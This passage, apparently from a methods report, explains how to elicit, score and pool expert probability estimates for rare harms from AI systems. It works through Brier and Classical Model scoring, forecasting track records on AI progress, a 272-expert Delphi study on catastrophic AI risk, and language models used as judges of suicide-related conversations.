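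A heavier penalty doesn't provide more evidence, though. Suppose each of the two experts uses their probability from the table for each of 100 questions. Under either score, the one who says 1 in 1,000 wins if no event happens, and the other wins if at least one does. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the worse expert has a 37% chance of winning, because that is the chance of no events.

MacKay also describes a score for exceptional events such as earthquakes, x ln q + 1 − q, where q is the expert's probability, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher is better. If the true probability is one in a million and a nervous expert says one in ten, the expert loses about 0.1 points every time nothing happens. When an earthquake does come, the logarithm term subtracts 2.3 points instead of 13.8, but this happens too rarely to make up for the other losses, so the score discourages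 experts from raising every estimate just to be safe.

Two mistakes in using scores are especially easy to make with rare harms. The first is to compare Brier scores from sets of events with different frequencies, which MacKay finds no fair way to do. If one event in 1,000 happens, an expert who always says zero gets an average score of 0.001, practically the same as an expert who knows the true rate. That score may look very good next to one from a test with common events. The second mistake is to give a prize only to the winner. This can make a proper score useless, because experts who are behind have a reason to give more extreme answers than they believe.

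### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests experts on quantities, such as rates, instead of single events. Analysts include seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know. For example, they might ask how many of a million conversations a company's reviewers confirmed as harmful last May. For each question, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which are the numbers they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

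If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of an expert who answers ten seed questions with ranges that are too narrow:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share (p) | Expected number | Observed number | Observed share (s) | s ln(s/p) |
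|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to 0.751. Multiplying this by twice the number of questions gives the test statistic, 15.0. It would be zero if the shares matched perfectly. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some mismatch by chance, and the statistic then roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly, which here is about 0.002.

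With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one, four, four and one true values fall in the four intervals. A perfect score would require half a true value below the 5th percentile, which is impossible. Hanea and Nane show that this expert's score could drop to 0.39 if four of the medians matched the truth exactly, because the test counts an exact match as part of the lower interval. The chi-square approximation is also poor with only ten questions. They therefore advise against reading much into the difference between two good scores, and treat any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as acceptable.

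Passing that threshold with ten questions is weak evidence of good calibration. An expert still scores 0.10 if only six of their ten 90% ranges contain the true value, with three values in each middle interval and two misses on each side. With the same proportions over twenty questions, the score would be 0.006. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop lasting a day or more.

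The information score measures how concentrated an expert's ranges are. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range:

information = Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the share of the background distribution that falls in each interval. For a percentage between 0 and 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, and 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. But 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the wide range, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

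The choice of background matters a great deal for a rare harm. With an even background from 0 to 100%, an expert who puts a rate between 1 and 100 per million would look extremely well informed, even though the upper end is 100 times the lower. Hanea and Nane suggest a logarithmic background when the panel's answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold step counts equally.

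The information score doesn't depend on whether the expert is right. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) points out that experts can give themselves a high score just by choosing percentiles close together. When analysts multiply the calibration and information scores to weight experts, calibration therefore matters far more, and information mainly separates experts with similar calibration.

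Many experts fail the calibration test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, review 33 applications of the model from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects including volcanoes, melting ice sheets and childhood obesity. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Hanea and Nane found a similar result in earlier studies, where 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05. These experts were answering questions about their own or neighbouring fields, so their titles and experience were evidently not enough to show that their ranges could be trusted.

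### When the event almost never happens

The Classical Model works with ten or twenty seed questions because each has a true value that can fall inside or outside the expert's range. When a question is whether a rare event will happen, the answer is nearly always "no", which is hardly informative. Hanea and Nane note that scoring experts on events instead of quantities requires many more seed questions, and that few studies have tried it.

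An expert who answers "1 in 1,000" to each of 100 independent questions expects 0.1 events on average. The table shows the chance that no event happens for different true probabilities.

| True probability | No event in 100 questions | No event in 300 | No event in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 74% |

By the rule of three, rejecting a probability of 1 in 100 takes about 300 questions without an event, and rejecting 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Hemming and colleagues recommend a maximum of 15 to 20 questions a day, so 300 questions would take a panel at least 15 days. The questions would also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about the same chatbot could all turn out the same way because of one good or bad safeguard.

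Experts who underestimate a rare harm can be easier to detect than those who overestimate it. If an expert gives each of 100 questions a probability of 1 in 1,000 and is right, the chance of two or more events is only about 0.5%, so two events would be strong evidence that the expert's estimate was too low. An expert who overestimates a rare harm can go on doing so for years without meeting contrary evidence.

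Analysts therefore look for related questions with more informative answers. They can ask experts about near misses, such as how many dangerous responses a filter will block next month. If the filter blocks 99 out of 100, there are 99 near misses for each response that reaches a user. Analysts can also ask about intermediate steps toward a harm. Even if nobody has seen a chatbot help cause a disaster, testers can count how often attackers get past its safeguards.

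Measured rates are probably the best substitute. Suppose a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Asking an expert to estimate the rate in last month's traffic is a better test than asking whether the next conversation will contain one. An expert who gives a range of 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300 has missed the true rate, and the analyst can see this from a single question. Ten or more such questions on different harms would be enough for the Classical Model. The measured rates must be accurate, because experts who know the real rate could fail if the answers include an automatic judge's uncorrected false flags.

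Skill on these substitutes may not carry over to the harm itself. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone good at one kind of estimation is good at another, and advise analysts to ask seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest. They cite two studies that compared experts' ranges for single quantities with their estimates of how quantities depend on each other. People who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other. This is a serious problem for harms that analysts break into steps, because an expert could estimate each step very well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the whole chain, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers. Seed questions about single steps would not reveal this error, and might favour the wrong experts.

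Seed questions can also differ in subject from the questions being studied. Hanea and Nane mention a study of a parasite in an oyster species. No data existed on that pair, so the analysts used seed questions about other pairs of parasite and oyster. Oyster specialists can say which biological differences matter. With AI outputs, it is harder to know how closely skill at forecasting blocked answers is related to skill at forecasting what a user will do after reading an answer that wasn't blocked.

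A seed test can still give reasons for distrust. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value six times out of ten on familiar rates, it would be surprising if they were reliable for a harm that nobody has seen. Passing the test is weaker evidence of reliability, and its value depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real one. But without any test, an analyst would have to judge experts by reputation or by how confident they sound, and the results from the 33 studies suggest that reputation is a poor guide. It therefore seems reasonable to use seed questions to find experts who overstate their knowledge, but a good score doesn't prove that a probability of one in a million is accurate.

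### The record on AI questions

Forecasts of ordinary events can be very well calibrated. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, found that events happened about as often as the market prices implied. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. AI progress has been particularly hard to forecast.

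The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
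| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Faster progress than people expected lies behind all four outcomes, so they weren't independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the experts' probability for the whole set would have been about 65 times the superforecasters'.

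Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. On questions about rare harms, someone who always predicts that nothing will happen will look skilled until a harm occurs.

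Later forecasts also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects further examples. Todd, a member of the same panel, predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The actual score was 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI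 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top forecasters had that summer put the chance of AI solving one within the year at 5%.

That last forecast alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, even if many of them share a cause. While many forecasts were too cautious, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast development, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

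### From AI progress to harm

An estimate of harm combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a judgement about what people will do with it. The two can be wrong in different directions, so these results don't mean that experts underestimate harm by a similar amount.

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance that a model able to plan a certain kind of attack will be available within a year. The expert puts the chance of an attack at 1% with such a model and 0.01% without one. The overall estimate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. If the model arrives early in the year, the expert's reasoning implies a risk of about 1%, nine times as high. Given the record on AI progress, experts should state the two parts separately, as SaferAI's panel did when it estimated risk at five levels of AI ability. Analysts can then test the forecast of ability within months and update the total without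 reconvening the panel.

Testing the 1% is much harder, and there is less reason to expect it to be too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters overestimated how quickly green technology would develop, so they don't underestimate every kind of change. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people known for good AI forecasts earned that reputation mostly on technical questions and have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. Many harms depend on those subjects, for example on whether a government acts on a warning or whether users come to trust a chatbot more than a doctor.

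Asking experts about a rare harm may push their estimates up. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people tended to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the 2022 tournament, adds that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A panel that spends a day discussing one disaster could easily give it too much weight. This error might partly cancel an underestimate of AI progress, but nobody knows by how much, so analysts can't simply multiply experts' estimates of harm by a correction factor.

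In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so the scores can't settle whose long-term estimates to believe. This doesn't rule out that more accurate forecasters judge long-term risks better, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right, and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes some about serious harms, such as deaths in public health emergencies and casualties from nuclear weapons.

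## Combining the estimates of several experts

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to a serious accident within a year, and they answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The developer needs a single number to decide whether to pay for another safeguard. Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated rule. The common rules all give about 50% when the answers are 40%, 50% and 60%, but for a rare harm their results can differ by a factor of more than 20.

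### Mean, median and geometric mean

| Rule | Result for the five answers | If 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10 | If 1 in a million becomes 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (add the probabilities and divide by five) | 1 in 450 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 450 |
| Median (take the middle answer) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the probabilities and take the fifth root) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 40,000 |

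The expert who says 1 in 100 contributes about 90% of the mean of the five estimates. If the other four had all answered zero, the mean would still be 1 in 500.

Taking the mean of the five experts' estimates can be reasonable. Suppose one of the experts is right and the developer has no idea which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the probability of an accident is a fifth of 1 in 100, plus a fifth of 1 in 1,000, and so on, which is the mean.

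The geometric mean makes more sense if all five experts are estimating the same number and each is off by some factor, with answers ten times too high about as common as answers ten times too low. These errors tend to cancel when the analyst averages the exponents, which here run from −2 to −6. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

The median works well when a few experts may be badly wrong, perhaps because they misread the question or typed a percentage as a proportion. But taking the median also discards the estimates of a better-informed minority. If two of five experts have heard about a flaw in the safeguards and say 1 in 10, while the other three have not and say 1 in 10,000, the median is 1 in 10,000.

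A decision-maker who compares costs with expected losses should usually use the mean. Suppose the accident would cost $1 billion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $1 million. At the mean estimate of 1 in 450, the expected loss is $2.2 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $100,000. A developer who finds all five experts equally credible should buy the safeguard, even though it would not be worth buying at three of their estimates.

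The developer should first talk to the expert who said 1 in 100, though. The mean of the other four estimates is 1 in 3,600, and at that probability the safeguard costs more than it saves. An expert who exaggerates to influence the decision can also shift the mean a lot.

When experts have estimated a chain of steps, the mean also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after multiplying the steps. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 50% chance and another gives each 10%. Their totals are about 3% and 1 in 100,000, which average 1.6%. If the analyst averages the experts at each step and then multiplies, the result is 0.24%, more than six times lower. Averaging first is the same mistake as averaging the success rates of skilled and unskilled attackers. If the experts disagree because one is generally more pessimistic about the defences, the analyst should multiply first.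 The geometric mean is 0.056% in either order.

### Averaging ranges

When experts give ranges, analysts using the IDEA protocol usually average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles in this way "a very common and rather severe mistake".

Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains only values that both consider very unlikely. The alternative is to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. The combined distribution then covers roughly 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends. Since each expert gives at most a 5% chance to values between 1 and 10, the combined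 distribution gives at most a 5% chance to the range of 5 to 6, compared with 90% when the ends are averaged.

Averaging distributions can also improve single-number predictions. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. This is because a few very high answers raise the average of the medians much more than they raise the median of the averaged distribution.

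Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from averaging the distributions with more weight on better-scoring experts. They describe this as a 46% and a 65% reduction in error, but the ratios imply reductions of about 32% and 39%. These are still large gains for a change in arithmetic, although the experts must supply ranges as well as best guesses.

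The comparison measured how close each prediction came to the true value, which isn't always what a decision-maker needs. For a harm that is usually mild and occasionally enormous, the median of the combined distribution may predict an ordinary year well but greatly understate the expected loss. To estimate expected loss, the analyst needs the mean of that distribution.

Averaging percentiles also has defenders, including Lichtendahl and others, whose 2013 recommendation Cooke and colleagues cite. One argument for it is that averaging distributions instead turns every disagreement into extra uncertainty, so a panel of well-calibrated experts can end up with a range that is too wide. Averaged ranges from the IDEA groups that answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef were fairly well calibrated. The danger is greatest when experts' ranges barely overlap, which may happen often for rare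 harms.

### Extremizing

Some forecasters move the pooled probability further from 50%, which is known as extremizing. Suppose two people start out giving an event an even chance. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence and raises the estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Averaging their estimates gives 80%, as if they had both found the same evidence, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%.

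A common formula is

new odds = (pooled odds)^a,

where a is greater than 1. In the example, a = 2 gives the right answer because the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the experts had all read the same reports, a should be close to 1. Analysts usually choose the value that would have worked best on past questions.

For a rare harm, this formula always lowers the estimate. With a = 1.5, a pooled probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in a million, and 1 in 450 becomes about 1 in 9,500. Some reduction might be justified, since people tend to overestimate rare events when asked about them. But the formula treats 50% as the experts' starting point, and hardly anyone starts by giving a disaster an even chance.

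Suppose instead that two experts start from a base rate of one in a million. Each finds separate evidence that makes the accident 100 times as likely, and so each says 1 in 10,000. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say about 1 in 100. Extremizing with a = 2 gives 1 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of a million. A better formula raises to the power a only the change from the starting odds:

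new odds = starting odds × (pooled odds / starting odds)^a.

Extremizing moves the combined estimate further from the experts' starting point, by a factor *a*. The analyst needs to know that starting point, and the experts may disagree about it too. There are also few past disasters to use in choosing *a*. A value that worked on questions about elections or prices could change the estimate of a rare harm a hundredfold, with no way to check the result. It therefore seems safer not to extremize unless the experts' starting point is clear and they clearly have separate evidence.

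### Giving better experts more weight

All the rules so far treat experts equally. Cooke's Classical Model instead weights each expert by how well calibrated and informative their answers to seed questions were. Cooke and colleagues tested such weights in 49 studies completed after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields.

Testing weights on the same questions used to set them would make the weights look too good, so Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation. They set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and compared performance weighting with equal weighting on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seed questions). Performance weighting got a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance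 weighting scoring higher in that many studies would be less than one in five million.

Performance weights did better than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, outweighed by the gain in informativeness. That is probably right for someone planning around a central estimate, but a regulator who wants to know how bad a harm could plausibly be might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

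The test is also weak at detecting ranges that are too narrow. With ten seed questions, each comparison uses only two, and an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time would still capture both true answers 36% of the time. Averaging over many splits only partly solves this, because every split reuses the same ten questions.

Much of the benefit of performance weighting comes from finding one very good expert. In studies where a single expert received all the weight, the combined score with performance weights was typically 2.0 times the score with equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. Giving one expert all the weight means ignoring the rest of the panel, which may be hard to explain to them or to a public that was promised the whole panel's judgement.

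Cooke and colleagues name Wilson, Farrow and Winkler among the critics who have asked whether differences in experts' scores reflect lasting skill. An expert may have been tired, or lucky with the choice of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the differences were due only to luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed those of 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

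This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weighting, which doesn't quite follow. Even when experts differ, ten questions can be too few to show reliably who is better, and equal weights may then do just as well. The cross-validation is more direct evidence that performance-based weights help.

The weights can be very unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights separately for every possible group of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of these the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Leaving out a few questions could therefore shift all the weight to a different expert. In the example of the five experts, such a shift could move the pooled estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge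 that cross-validation supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

Performance weighting is also hard to carry out. Cooke and colleagues write that finding good seed questions requires close study of the subject and preferably a specialist on the team, and that one-to-one interviews with experts take time and money. They consider the shortage of qualified analysts the biggest obstacle, since the analyst must also explain the method well enough for the client to defend it to superiors. For rare harms from AI, the seed questions may also test a different skill from the one experts need to estimate those harms.

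The evidence favours weighting experts by their performance on seed questions when those questions closely resemble the real one. For a harm nobody has seen, it would be more cautious to use equal weights for the main result, and then show how the estimate changes without the experts who did badly on the seed questions. If it changes a lot, the client should look at those experts' reasons before relying on either figure.

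### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. In three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

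Saeri and colleagues took the equally weighted mean of the experts' answers and used no seed questions. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the mean probability of catastrophic harm is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column is estimated from the width of the confidence interval and the number of experts.

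| Risk | Experts in this field | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Standard deviation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | about 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | about 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | about 29 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | about 20 points |
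| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | about 20 points |

The interval 16.9–26.4% shows how precisely the study measured the average answer of people like those on the panel. The experts' own answers were much further apart, and in every row the standard deviation is larger than the mean. (If some experts skipped the question, the true spread would be a little smaller.) A probability can't be below zero, so a spread this large means that some experts gave answers far above the mean while many others were below it. For example, if three quarters of the experts had said 6% and a quarter had said 68%, the mean would be 21.5%, the standard deviation about 27 points, and the median 6%. Other patterns with a higher median would fit the same mean and standard deviation.

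Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. Their main chart shows how the average expert divided the 100 points among the five levels. Readers can easily mistake this division for the spread between experts.

The mean can also stay high when most of the panel considers a catastrophe very unlikely. The panel's mean probability of catastrophe remains above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24, even if organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. But the mean would be 5% if one expert in ten answered 50% and everyone else answered zero.

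Recruitment may have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues emailed 826 people from their own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 experts seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Everyone needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research, but Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each row of the table comes from a different group. People often study a risk because they think it is serious, though they may also know more about it.

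Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to a large number of experts to measure uncertainty, and want to distinguish sharply between surveys and structured expert judgement. The Delphi study has features of both. It recruited experts as a survey would, but its definitions, written reasons and repeated rounds gave them a chance to correct misunderstandings. Saeri and colleagues say they chose specialists because general forecasters would know too little to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to ask specialists to rank the risks, but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities, which nobody tested.

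### What counted as a catastrophe

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale in any of eight other areas, such as privacy and democracy. An expert who gave catastrophe a 20% chance might have been thinking mainly of financial losses. The 21.5% is therefore an estimate of the chance of any of these outcomes, and the chance of more than a million deaths could be much lower.

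Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. Spread over five years, the new threshold is still only $20 billion a year, and one expert on the panel doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below that. Someone who adds up these losses would call them a catastrophe by 2030, but someone picturing a single disaster might not. Raising the threshold also left a gap in the scale, because "severe" losses end at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion therefore belongs to no level. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold.

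The definition of "catastrophe" makes the estimates hard to compare with other forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. That is about 70 times lower than 21.5%, but the two surveys may define "catastrophe" differently. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also say that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, which is a wide margin when the question is whether a risk exceeds 10%.

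Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by one of the researchers. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause of these harms and not just AI. If they would hardly change, experts might be attributing risks to AI that would exist without it, because AI is becoming part of almost everything. No reply from the researchers appears under the comment. The paper doesn't answer the question, because it compares two levels of effort to control AI and includes no estimate for a world without AI. The question is most relevant to harms such as fraud, inequality and environmental damage, which have many other causes, and less relevant to harms from AI systems that pursue their own goals. Asking experts for a baseline without AI would help answer it.

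The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be added together. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the same events would trigger many of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this joint probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

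### Publishing the spread

The paper describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and calls 10% a reference level for comparing risks. Public summaries have been less careful. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe and that most risk-governance frameworks would consider this intolerable. In The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the lead researchers, says that the experts judged the probability of catastrophic outcomes to be at least 10%. Neither summary reports how much the experts' estimates varied.

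The conclusion that these risks need more attention may still be right, because even a 2% chance of a million deaths in five years would be alarming. But the pooling rule matters for a threshold such as 10%, since the same answers could have a mean well above it and a median well below it.

The meaning of a pooled figure can be unclear without the spread of the estimates. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) adds that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This may be a misreading of the 21.5% mean probability, or it may refer to the 21.6% of experts who chose dangerous capabilities as one of their three main concerns. A mean of 21.5% could in principle come from a panel in which about a fifth of the experts are certain of catastrophe and the rest rule it out, or from one in which every expert estimates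 21.5%. The confidence intervals make both patterns very unlikely, since the standard deviation would be about 41 points in the first case and zero in the second, but few readers will work that out.

If everyone on a panel says 21.5%, asking more experts of the same kind probably won't change the estimate much, and the main question is what to do about the risk. If the panel is split, it may be worth finding out why before choosing an expensive response, especially if an experiment could show which side is right.

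Discussion doesn't always close such a gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who worked together on estimating the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. If the two groups are weighted equally, the mean is about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%. Neither number represents what either group believes, and reporting only one of them would hide the fact that the groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

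Adding more experts doesn't solve this problem and can make it harder to see. If 12,000 experts disagreed as much as the 120 in the Delphi study, the confidence interval for the mean would shrink from about five points on either side to half a point. The mean would look very precise, but the standard deviation between experts would still be about 27 points.

Researchers can avoid this by publishing every expert's answer without names, or at least the median, the quartiles, and the shares of experts who answered below 1% and above 50%. For a rare harm, a chart with a logarithmic scale would be more useful than one with an ordinary percentage scale, on which 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million look the same. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so others can calculate the medians and see how many of the 18 risks stay above 10%.

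## Language models as raters and as simulated experts

Human judgement is slow and expensive, whether people are labelling outputs or estimating probabilities. One person would need about eight years to read a million responses, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Language models can do either job far faster. Lorenz and Fritz paid $11.81 to have GPT-5.5 sort 1,862 written explanations by the kinds of reasoning in them. At that price, labelling a million items would cost about $6,300. They also repeated SaferAI's study of ransomware with five simulated experts in 11 minutes, for about $11.

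Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its labels with human labels. This makes the case for the judge partly circular, and the judge can inherit the faults in the human labels. If the clinicians who provide those labels all miss a subtle hint of suicidal intent, a judge that also misses it will score higher than one that detects it.

### Judges compared with people

In the VERA-MH study of conversations about suicide, Bentley and colleagues gave four models the same rating form as the clinicians. Agreement with the clinicians' consensus, measured by alpha, was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77.

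Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges but caught the smallest share of the "high potential for harm" ratings, 77%, so alpha alone doesn't show which judge is best at finding harm. GPT-5.2 caught the largest share, 85%. That is a difference of only seven or eight ratings, and even GPT-5.2 missed about one in seven. When an individual clinician had chosen one of the two milder labels, GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" about 6% of the time. This false positive rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline conversations, but at anywhere near 6%, false positives would far outnumber true cases of a rare harm.

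Running the same judge again doesn't help much. Across five runs, each model's alpha with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, so most of its mistakes will recur.

Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was rating. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. The gap could reflect favouritism towards its own output, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations. Bentley and colleagues had noticed in practice rounds that longer, more complex replies were harder to rate consistently. A judge validated on an older chatbot may therefore do worse on a newer one. Belli and colleagues cite these results as grounds for trusting the judge in the current version of VERA-MH, but Bentley and colleagues tested an earlier version and say that later ones need their own validation.

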